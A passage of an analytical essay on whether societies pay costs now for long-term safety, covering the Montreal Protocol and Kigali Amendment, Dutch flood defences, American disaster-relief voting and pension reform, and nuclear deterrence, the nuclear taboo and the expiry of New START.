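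Some economists doubt that the Montreal Protocol changed much. They argue that because countries join treaties voluntarily, a treaty merely records what its members would have done anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation, and concluded that the Protocol did have an effect. The sceptics' argument is reasonable for the United States and the first 50% cut, since by the EPA's figures the country would have gained by making that cut alone. The argument is much weaker for countries that were planning to make more CFCs.

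### Paying the poorer countries

India, one of those countries, planned to expand both production and use and at first resisted joining, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts. Poorer countries had used few CFCs and argued that those who had caused the problem should bear the burden. The 1987 text allowed them to increase their use up to a fixed level for ten years before making the same 50% cut, but it gave them no money.

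In 1990 rich countries agreed to pay poor countries' extra cost of complying through a Multilateral Fund, which began with $240 million and had received more than $2.5 billion by 2009. India joined the treaty in 1992. Barrett thinks both the payments and the trade ban were necessary. The fund covered what a poor country would lose by joining, and the ban penalized countries that stayed out. The ban alone would have looked like bullying and might have provoked retaliation, and if there had been only the fund, a country could have held out for larger payments.

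This arrangement required much less generosity than one might think from the sums involved. By the EPA's figures, participation by the rest of the world was worth a further $2,200 billion to the United States alone. As with smallpox, a rich country could have paid the entire bill and still gained overall, but this time the rich countries did pay.

### Fear of the sun

Other observers give more credit to public feeling. Jagers and colleagues, who regard the Montreal Protocol as a rare success among large-scale problems, point out that skin cancer was a tangible danger that was easy to explain. The ozone hole was even easier to explain, because the evening news could show it in false-colour satellite images. On this reading, people acted because they feared for themselves and their children, and a problem without such a picture would not get such a treaty.

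The drop in aerosol sales after 1974 is the best evidence for this view. Demand more than halved even though there was no treaty or ban, consumers had no assurance that anyone else would stop, and each can made a negligible difference. Simple self-interest cannot explain that, although switching to a roll-on deodorant required little sacrifice.

Fear explains the treaty itself less well. Europeans read about the same cancers and the same hole, but their governments opposed deep cuts until late in the negotiations, while their chemical firms were behind the Americans on substitutes. Scientists had also not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. Aircraft were collecting the decisive measurements over Antarctica in the same weeks that diplomats were gathering in Montreal. Skin cancer mainly threatens pale-skinned people, so fear of it does little to explain why India joined.

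Fear probably mattered most because of when it came and how it affected a few people. Sunstein quotes a history of the negotiations that gives most of the credit for the 50% cut to "an activist faction of U.S. officials", who held to an extreme position through months of growing opposition at home and abroad. Like the abolitionists in Parliament, they were a committed minority in a country whose public would approve of the result. But they asked the public to give up little, while the abolitionists asked for a larger sacrifice over sugar.

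The ozone case fits Jonas's view of when fear can take the place of virtue, because the country that used the most CFCs expected millions of its own citizens to die if ozone loss continued. The Montreal Protocol shows that humanity can solve a slow, invisible and global problem, but this self-interest makes it weak evidence that people will make real sacrifices for strangers.

### The gases that came next

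Many of the replacements were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 their consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year as air conditioning spread. After seven years of negotiation and a final all-night session, delegates in Kigali agreed on 15 October 2016 to bring HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. The Kigali Amendment requires rich countries to cut them by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries must cut theirs by 80% by 2045, and a smaller group, including India and the Gulf states, has until 2047 to reach 85%.

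According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The secretariat, which administers the treaty, expects the amendment to prevent 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026) reports that 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment by mid-November 2026.

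The Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs, is harder to explain if the Montreal Protocol worked only because people feared skin cancer, since HFCs do not raise that risk. But the other conditions that helped the protocol succeed were still present. Substitutes existed for many uses, the fund and the expert panel were in place, and American manufacturers with newer refrigerants to sell lobbied for US ratification, which came in 2022. The amendment's ban on trading HFCs with non-members does not begin until 2033, so most countries joined long before it could affect them. They may have joined in anticipation of the ban, or a habit of cooperation may have made the threat less necessary.

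Money has become harder to find. Before the members met in Kigali again in November 2026, their expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica. The members agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million is new. This is about 57% of the panel's lowest estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat describes it as adequate.

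### The layer in 2026

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen only about a third of the way back to what it was before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, nearly eighty years after the treaty, as reported in the World Meteorological Organization (WMO)'s *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). WMO and the UN Environment Programme have published the executive summary of the next assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2026*, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

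The ozone hole's size varies so much between years that one year is weak evidence of a trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres, more than twice that of the United States. NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. He also sees the hole's later formation in recent years as a sign of healing. Suzanne Paulson, an atmospheric scientist quoted by Kovac (2026) in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*,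 is more cautious and says recovery has been slower than scientists predicted.

Old building insulation and landfills still leak CFCs, as Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) notes. The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed very little would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that rising emissions from this source, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay recovery by up to a decade. The atmosphere also contains more HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can account for. The treaty's members responded in November by encouraging one another to share measurements voluntarily.

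Ostrom's farmers could watch each other directly, but detecting harm to the ozone layer depends on a network of instruments, which has already helped expose one serious breach. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising, and measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan linked much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. According to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), WMO warned in September that the network of ground stations is now shrinking. In Kigali the members discussed building new stations in the regions that have fewest, mostly in the global South. They agreed that this was important but not on how the stations should operate, and adopted no decision.

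## Flood defence and disaster preparation within one country

The Montreal Protocol needed a trade ban because no authority could order countries to protect the ozone layer. Within one country, a parliament can tax everybody and punish those who refuse to pay, so the main obstacle left is the delay before the benefits arrive. Flood defence and disaster preparation show whether people will pay now for safety later. The Dutch have long faced this choice, because the sea or the rivers could flood almost 60% of their country.

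### The spade in the dike

From the thirteenth century, Dutch landowners ran many of their dikes through water boards, local bodies that inspected the dikes and fined those who neglected them. Often each farm had to maintain its own stretch. By custom, a farmer who could no longer afford the work stuck his spade in the dike and gave up his land, and whoever pulled it out took over the farm and the duty.

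A dike can fail at its weakest stretch, much as smallpox eradication could fail in a single country, so neighbours had good reason to watch each other. They saw less reason to prepare for a storm worse than any they remembered, because a dike that had always held looked high enough. By 1950 the Netherlands had more than 2,500 water boards, many of them too small and poor to rebuild their dikes.

Dutch state engineers knew the danger well before the flood of 1953. In 1939 Pieter Wemelsfelder used tide records to estimate how often surges would exceed the highest yet measured. His colleague Johan van Veen warned during the 1940s that many dikes were too low, but after the war governments gave priority to rebuilding. Van Veen's latest proposals for closing the estuaries of the southwest had only just reached the ministry when a storm broke the dikes there on the night of 31 January 1953 and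 killed 1,836 people.

Dutch engineers learned little from the 1953 flood, but politicians became willing to pay for better defences. Within three weeks the government had appointed a Delta Commission, and in 1958 parliament passed a law to carry out its plan. As with slavery in eighteenth-century Britain, informed people had recognised the problem years before anyone with power acted on it.

The commission had to decide how much safety was enough, and the mathematician David van Dantzig treated this as a question of cost. In an invented example, a dike protects property worth €20 billion, the chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000 a year, and each extra metre of height costs €200 million and makes a flood ten times less likely. Flood losses average €20 million a year. The first extra metre cuts them to €2 million, and at a 3% discount rate the saving of €18 million a year is worth €600 million.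 A second metre saves only another €1.8 million a year, worth €60 million, which is less than it costs.

The commission decided that defences on the crowded coast of Holland should withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years, and it set lower standards for less populated areas. From then on, governments had a numerical standard to meet and did not have to persuade voters of the danger each time a dike needed work.

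The Delta Works, a system of dams and storm barriers, took until 1997 to complete. Fishermen and environmentalists opposed the plan to dam one estuary, the Eastern Scheldt, and in the 1970s the Dutch government chose instead to build a barrier that closes only in storms. People who stood to lose from the dam thus made the project more expensive but did not stop it. The barrier opened in 1986 and cost about €2.5 billion, far more than a dam would have.

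### A plan for 2100

In 1995 high rivers in the Netherlands forced some 250,000 people to leave their homes, although the dikes held. Ten years later Hurricane Katrina flooded much of New Orleans. The Dutch government appointed a second Delta Commission in 2007, under the former agriculture minister Cees Veerman, although the country had not had another flood like that of 1953. In 2008 the commission advised the country to prepare for a sea 0.65 to 1.3 metres higher by 2100. The work would cost €1.2 billion to €1.6 billion a year until 2050, or about €75 to €100 per inhabitant, and somewhat less after that.

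The Dutch parliament agreed to a permanent Delta Programme, with its own fund and a commissioner who reports to the cabinet every year. Since 2017 the law has also required that, by 2050, nobody living behind a dike should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. To meet this standard, each stretch of dike has its own maximum chance of flooding, mostly between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000 a year. According to the Delta Programme's *Delta Plan*, the ministry and the water boards split the cost of upgrading dikes equally. The boards raise their own taxes, so their half does not compete with hospitals or schools in the national budget.

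Dutch flood defence is evidence against Savulescu and Persson's forecast that democracy is likely to fail to deal with long-term shared threats. It is weaker evidence of concern for future people, because a higher dike protects the voters who pay for it as soon as it is finished. But the Dutch did go further than their own safety required. People on the high ground in the east help pay for the polders in the west, and the 2008 commission planned for a sea level that few taxpayers of the time would live to see.

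Funding for Dutch flood defences has not kept up with the plan. NL Times' *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses* (2023) reported that about 2,000 kilometres of defences need strengthening by 2050, up from the government's 2014 estimate of 1,500. The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* puts the programme's costs for 2015 to 2050 at about €38 billion and its budget at €29 billion. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reported that the commissioner, Co Verdaas, said in September 2026 that the country must at least double its water spending from about 1% of GDP. The latest programme, summarised by Deltaprogramma (2026), keeps the 2050 goal and prepares for the storm barriers to reach the end of their working lives in the second half of the century.

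A separate fund gives only partial protection from yearly politics. According to a budget paper on Rijksfinanciën, the government's budget site, the cabinet had withheld the Delta Fund's compensation for inflation and moved spending from one year to another. In October 2026 the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, took €567 million meant for river and coastal nature from 2033 and assigned it to the upkeep of bridges and locks. Planners had also hoped to use some of that money for islands that would shield two towns from storms (Eikelboom, 2026, *Karremans haalt pot geld leeg voor herstel rivier- en deltanatuur*).

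Karremans told parliament that all parties, including his own, had kept asking for new projects, which left too little for maintenance. According to Dagblad010's *Karremans looft ingenieurs waterwerken, oppositie wil plannen* (2026), opposition members used the same debate to call for more room for new projects.

Drought is a rough comparison for flood defence, because the same commissioner and fund cover both. The Delta Programme puts progress towards its 2050 goal at 82% for floods and about 10% for water shortages, though the second figure is very uncertain. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Concerns about Freshwater* (2026) found that nearly three-quarters of the freshwater measures it examined had run late, and that late measures almost always cost more than planned. Flood defence has a legal standard and a past disaster that is taught in Dutch schools, while drought has no such disaster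 and the programme is still setting targets for water supply. Dike builders also had a head start of several centuries, so the comparison cannot show how much the legal standard or the disaster matters.

### Relief and preparation in American elections

Voters in the United States seem to reward disaster relief rather than the kind of preventive work the Dutch built. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal disaster spending in about 3,100 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and accounted for national swings, so a county's usual politics could not explain the result.

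Where federal relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparation, such as flood control and planning for hurricanes, won no votes at all. Presidents spent accordingly:

| Election | Relief per person, previous three years | Preparation per person, previous three years | Preparation for each dollar of relief |
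|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | 28 cents |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | 14 cents |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | 3 cents |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | 5 cents |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | 1 cent |

These figures leave out grants to fire services, which grew after the attacks of September 2001 and mostly concerned terrorism.

Healy and Malhotra then estimated what the neglected spending would have saved. Counties that had received 1% more for preparation over the previous two election cycles suffered about 0.105% less damage in the next one. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49 million, while the extra 1% cost $6.7 million. By their estimate, each dollar saved about $7.37 in one cycle and about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and for defences wearing out.

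The $15 is a rough estimate. The margin of error they report for the 0.105% gives a range of roughly $3 to $27. They also warn that the $15 is an average, and that the next dollar would save less if governments had already chosen the most urgent projects. The National Institute of Building Sciences, an American research body, later estimated that federal mitigation grants save about $6 per dollar. Even at $3 per dollar, preparation is a good investment.

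### What voters can see

Some of Healy and Malhotra's own tests suggest that something other than impatience, which the word "myopic" implies, explains how people voted. Relief in the year before an election won no more votes than relief spread over three years, so voters were not simply forgetting earlier help. Preparation won no votes even when a project started and finished within one president's term, so confusion over whom to credit was probably not the main problem. Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals, but not relief spent on shared work such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparation spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would have rewarded such payments.

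Later research has supported the finding about relief more often than the one about preparation. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller studied the Elbe flood of August 2002, which struck Germany weeks before a national election. The governing party gained about seven percentage points in the flooded areas, and about a quarter of that gain lasted until the next election three years later. In the United States, John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found that voters punished presidents who refused a governor's request for disaster aid.

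Scholars disagree about whether such voting is irrational. Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that voters can rationally respond to events no politician controls, because those events give them a chance to learn about the people in office. Voters can see after a hurricane whether a president can organise help, but they learn little from a levee until water reaches it. Sean Gailmard and John Patty make a related argument in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that voters who cannot tell a necessary project from a favour to a contractor may be right to distrust both. If so, the failure comes from limits on what voters can observe, and better information would help more than greater concern for the future.

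Some voters have backed preparation when they could picture the danger. In 2006, the year after Katrina, 64% of Californians approved a $4.1 billion bond measure for flood control, mostly for levees in the Central Valley. It won 67% in Los Angeles County, which had little to gain directly. But concern can fade quickly, even among victims. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there chose flood protection in a survey that asked for their single top concern. The difference in questions explains some of the drop, but probably not all of it.

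### Pensions and safe majorities

In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs examined when elected governments impose costs now for gains decades later, using pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States since the late nineteenth century. A government can pay today's pensions out of today's contributions, or it can collect more than it needs and invest the surplus so that later workers pay less. Governments have sometimes chosen the second option, even though it makes current voters pay more.

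Jacobs finds that ministers invest now for a later gain only under three conditions. They must feel safe enough to survive the anger of those who pay, and they must believe that the investment will produce the gain. The groups that would bear the cost must also lack the power to block the plan or push the cost onto somebody else.

Canada met these conditions in the 1990s. Its chief actuary had calculated that the national pension fund would run out by 2015, and that contributions would then have to reach about 14% of covered earnings by 2030. In 1997 the federal government and most provinces agreed to raise contributions from about 6% to 9.9% within six years and invest the surplus. The opposition to the governing Liberals was split among four parties, so angry voters had no obvious alternative.

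The United States tried something similar in 1935, when Franklin Roosevelt's administration planned a large reserve for Social Security, the national pension. Critics doubted that the reserve would be real saving and thought later politicians would spend it. In 1939 Congress scaled back the plan by bringing benefits forward and postponing a rise in contributions. The Delta Fund carries the same risk, so even voters willing to pay for protection in 2060 may refuse to pay into a fund that a minister can empty in 2033.

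In Jacobs's account, voters do not need foresight themselves, as long as they leave a government with foresight in office or lack a better choice. His argument is therefore compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, since politicians who fear no rival can adopt policies that win no votes. The sacrifice is limited, however, because pension contributors expect to draw a pension, and the later workers they spare belong to their own country.

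### After the disaster, or before it

Governments sometimes act before a disaster, and a disaster does not guarantee that they will act. Canada acted on a forecast about eighteen years before its pension fund would have run out. Healy and Malhotra found that ordinary damage in a county did not lead to more spending on preparation there. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began to improve the levees. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005. The Dutch also needed decades after the 1953 flood, but they had written a flood protection standard into policy and kept building as memories faded.

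Disasters matter most where nobody is officially responsible for announcing the danger. Wemelsfelder and van Veen had the relevant figures before 1953, but no law required a minister to respond to them. Canada's actuary had to report regularly, and the Dutch commissioner now must too, with a full review every six years. According to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the cabinet has also welcomed a "future ambassador" for water, a role like the "imaginary future person" in the laboratory experiments.

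Rules can make up for some of the foresight that voters lack if doing nothing has unwelcome consequences. Under Canada's pension reform, if an actuary's report shows that contributions are too low and ministers cannot agree what to do, contributions rise automatically and pensions stop keeping pace with prices. Politicians have to act to avoid both, and so far they have never let the rule take effect.

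In answers on 1848.nl, a site that tracks parliamentary papers, the Dutch ministry confirms that the law requires all the main flood defences to meet the standard before 2050, but it leaves any decision on extra money until 2030. If the work falls behind, no tax rises automatically to fund it, and the people living behind the unfinished dikes bear the risk.

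## Nuclear weapons since 1945

Nobody can calculate the yearly chance of nuclear war, and no government has promised to keep it below any figure. By contrast, Dutch engineers can estimate how likely a dike is to fail in a given year, and Dutch law limits that chance. Persson and Savulescu treat nuclear war and climate change as the two main dangers facing a humanity they consider morally unfit. A nuclear war would be sudden, but the risk of one accumulates over the years, because each year adds a small chance of disaster that no country can remove alone. Most of the people exposed to that risk have not been born.

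Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since August 1945, although nine countries now have them. Fear, moral restraint and luck could each explain this.

### Fear of retaliation

Deterrence prevents an attack by making the attacker expect unbearable damage in return, even if retaliation is not certain. To use invented numbers, if a country would gain 1 from a surprise attack and lose 1,000 from retaliation, it should expect a net loss from attacking whenever the chance of retaliation is above 1 in 1,000. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had missiles on submarines, which a first strike could not reliably destroy. Each government therefore had reason to hold back even if it cared nothing for the other's people. Jonas thought fear could stand in for virtue in this kind of danger.

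Deterrence does not prevent smaller wars. When India and Pakistan fought briefly in May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Both sides then took steps to avoid escalation.

Fear also does little to help with mistakes. A leader who wrongly believes that enemy missiles are in the air has about half an hour, often less, before they could destroy his own land-based missiles, and his fear of losing them becomes a reason to launch them.

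On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames. In later interviews with the *Washington Post* and the BBC, Petrov said he had not been sure, but he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellite system. He also said that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, trained to obey, and that he was the only one with a civilian education. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might well have waited for radar to confirm the launch. But the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and its leaders were unusually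 ready to believe in an American attack.

The other famous near miss came during the Cuban Missile Crisis, on 27 October 1962. American destroyers were dropping practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. He said the captain calmed down after talking to two other officers, one of them Vasili Arkhipov. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired past it and the captain could have mistaken the shots for an attack. The accounts differ too much for the details of either to be reliable, but they agree that a few tired men, out of contact with Moscow, had to judge whether a war had started.

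In both incidents the outcome depended on one or two people's judgement under pressure. Petrov's civilian training may have helped, but it was not the reason he was on duty.

### Hotlines, treaties and surplus warheads

Governments responded to the Cuban crisis by reducing the chance of misunderstanding. In June 1963 the two superpowers agreed to set up a direct line between their leaders (Woolf, 2026, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*). The hotline cost almost nothing and served both sides, so agreeing to it required no sacrifice. Two months later they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban answered public alarm about radioactive fallout, but it did little to slow the growth of arsenals because it allowed underground tests.

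Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. President John F. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa dismantled six bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

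The NPT is only part of the explanation, since many of the countries that could have built a bomb were already under American or Soviet protection. But a country has less reason to build one if it can trust inspectors to find out whether its neighbour is building one. To that extent the treaty is self-enforcing, at least among neighbours who would all prefer not to have the bomb.

The superpowers built far more weapons than deterrence needed. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, put the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and the present total at 12,187, a fall of 83%. Most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit recent arms control. Woolf notes that the treaties of the 1970s limited missile launchers without reducing warheads, while the later treaties required cuts. By then relations had improved, and both governments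 had decided they could be safe with fewer weapons.

This seems to fit the sceptics' view of the ozone treaty, that an agreement merely records what its members would have done anyway. The arms treaties probably did more than that, because each side could cut faster when inspectors confirmed that the other was cutting too. Still, the cuts mostly removed surplus weapons, and going to zero would be much harder. If two countries have 4,000 warheads each, a country gains nothing by hiding 50 more, but if both claim to have none, 50 hidden warheads could decide a war. The last weapons are the most valuable to keep, and no inspector could prove that they were gone.

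### What eighty years of peace can prove

The long peace does not by itself show that the arrangements work. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, independent of other years, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be 0.99^80, or about 45%.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | At least one war in 80 years | No war in 80 years | At least one war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
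| 0.1% | 8% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 55% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% | 80% | 20% | 87% |
| 5% | 98% | 2% | 99% |

Eighty years without nuclear war are good evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but they do little to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. Someone who in 1945 thought those two figures equally likely, and ruled out all others, should now give the 1% figure a chance of about one in three. The chance of a nuclear war over the next century would be about 10% at the lower yearly risk and 63% at the higher.

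The evidence may be weaker still, because only survivors can look back on the record. Philosophers disagree about how much this selection effect should matter.

The risk varies from year to year. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If one in three was right, those thirteen days carried about as much risk as 40 years at 1% a year. Near misses offer another way to estimate the yearly risk. If, hypothetically, one serious false alarm or clash happens every ten years and one in twenty leads to war, the yearly chance is 0.5%. Historians can roughly count the incidents they know about, but the share that would lead to war is a guess. The Petrov incident can support a high estimate because the warning system failed, or a low one because Petrov judged correctly that the alarm was false.

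The danger is also easy to neglect. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, a president faces a chance of about 4% over a four-year term. Taking a political risk to halve that would probably make no visible difference during the term, so voters would have nothing to reward. Healy and Malhotra found a similar problem with natural disasters, where voters reward spending on relief but not on preparedness, such as levees.

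### The taboo

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the American political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. She examines American decisions about Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. The United States was the only country with the bomb until 1949. It later accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, though neither North Korea nor North Vietnam had any. Non-nuclear countries have also attacked nuclear ones, apparently without expecting a nuclear reply, as Argentina did when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

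Tannenwald attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 to a taboo, a shared belief that using them first is wrong in itself, not just unwise. Once people hold this belief, they stop weighing first use against other options.

Some of the best evidence for the nuclear taboo comes from leaders who disliked it. According to the record of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they must somehow destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". In April 1972, on a White House tape, Richard Nixon told Henry Kissinger that he would rather use the nuclear bomb in Vietnam, and Kissinger answered that it would be too much. Eisenhower, Dulles and Nixon seem not to have felt the taboo very strongly, but they probably held back because they expected that allies and voters did. Politicians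 who did not share the abolitionists' convictions likewise acted against the slave trade because enough other people cared.

There were also practical reasons for restraint. In 1966 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage in Vietnam, where the targets were small and scattered, and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side ever obtained such weapons. Colin Powell, the top American general during the Gulf War, wrote in his memoirs that he had ordered a study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops and found that it would take a considerable number to damage a single armoured division. Either study gave a president reason not to use the bomb, even without any moral scruple. It is hard to separate the taboo's effect from these practical reasons because nuclear weapons have seldom been both useful and safe to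 use.

### Asking the public

A survey can stipulate that nuclear weapons would be useful and safe. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think that Using Nuclear Weapons is a Taboo* (2011), published when the first such experiment circulated, explained that if using nuclear weapons is taboo, opposition should not disappear when the weapon becomes more effective. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans a scenario in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a remote site in Syria. The president could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either would kill about 1,000 civilians. The researchers varied only the chance of success.

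When the nuclear and conventional strikes each had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of people preferred the nuclear one. That share rose to about 39% when the conventional strike's chance fell to 70%, and to about 51% when it fell to 45%. Those who still objected mostly feared setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies.

The first figure shows an aversion, since people who saw no difference between the weapons would have split about evenly. But about a third of the public gave up that aversion for a better chance of destroying one building. The fear of setting a precedent is also closer to deterrence than to morality, because it is about what might happen to Americans.

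Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) then presented a scenario with more deaths. Iran sinks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the war stalls. The president can march on Tehran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, its second-largest city. When the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, about 56% of respondents preferred it to the march. When it would kill two million, about 48% preferred it, and nearly 60% said they would approve if the president used it. When the alternative to the march was a conventional air raid that would kill 100,000 civilians, about 67% preferred the raid.

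The two million deaths amount to 100 civilians for each soldier saved, so almost half of the participants gave an Iranian civilian's life at most a hundredth of the weight of an American soldier's. Some were also motivated by the belief that the civilians were partly responsible for their government and deserved punishment. This is a nearly pure example of parochial altruism and the strongest evidence from the nuclear case for Persson and Savulescu's account of human psychology.

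The only sign of the nuclear taboo in this experiment was a gap of about eleven points between the nuclear bomb and an air raid with the same death toll. The prohibition on deliberately killing civilians had even less effect.

Critics replied that the wording of the questions had produced much of this support. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that such tests give people fictitious scenarios without real political stakes or context. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran survey in 2020 and found that support fell when they first asked people about ethics and the laws of war. In *Still Taboo?* (2021), Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells found that support also fell when people read vivid descriptions of what the bomb does to its victims. In a real war, most such descriptions would appear only after the first bomb had been used. A team that included Sagan and Valentino later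 found that Americans were not unusual, since many people in Britain, France and Israel would also accept nuclear use.

Members of the public do not give launch orders. Reid Pauly studied 26 war games that American officials and experts played during the Cold War, and found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none. Like the survey participants, these players knew that nobody would really die, yet they held back more. They may have had stronger moral objections, or they may only have thought harder about the consequences.

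Mutual fear doesn't seem to me to be a sign of moral progress, but it is a better explanation than moral restraint for why the two superpowers never fought each other. Moral restraint probably mattered more where retaliation was unlikely, and there mostly because leaders expected condemnation.

If the surveys are right, leaders may be overestimating how strongly their own voters would condemn the use of nuclear weapons. A president who learned this would have one less reason not to use them.

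### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. It expired on 5 February 2026. PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (2026) reported that this left the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century.

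Russia had offered to keep to New START's limits informally for another year, and the United States never formally answered. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that President Donald Trump wanted a new and better treaty instead. American officials objected that New START did not cover Russia's short-range weapons or China's growing arsenal. The Russian foreign minister said his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reports that talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, and that the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday".

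The obstacle is partly one of numbers. China has long refused to negotiate until the two larger powers make deep cuts, and the United States does not want to limit itself while China builds. Kristensen and colleagues estimate the arsenals at the start of 2026 as follows:

| Country | Warheads available to the military | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
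| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, are on high alert and could be launched in response to a false alarm like Petrov's. Now that New START has ended, the two countries no longer declare official data, so each government will have to guess more.

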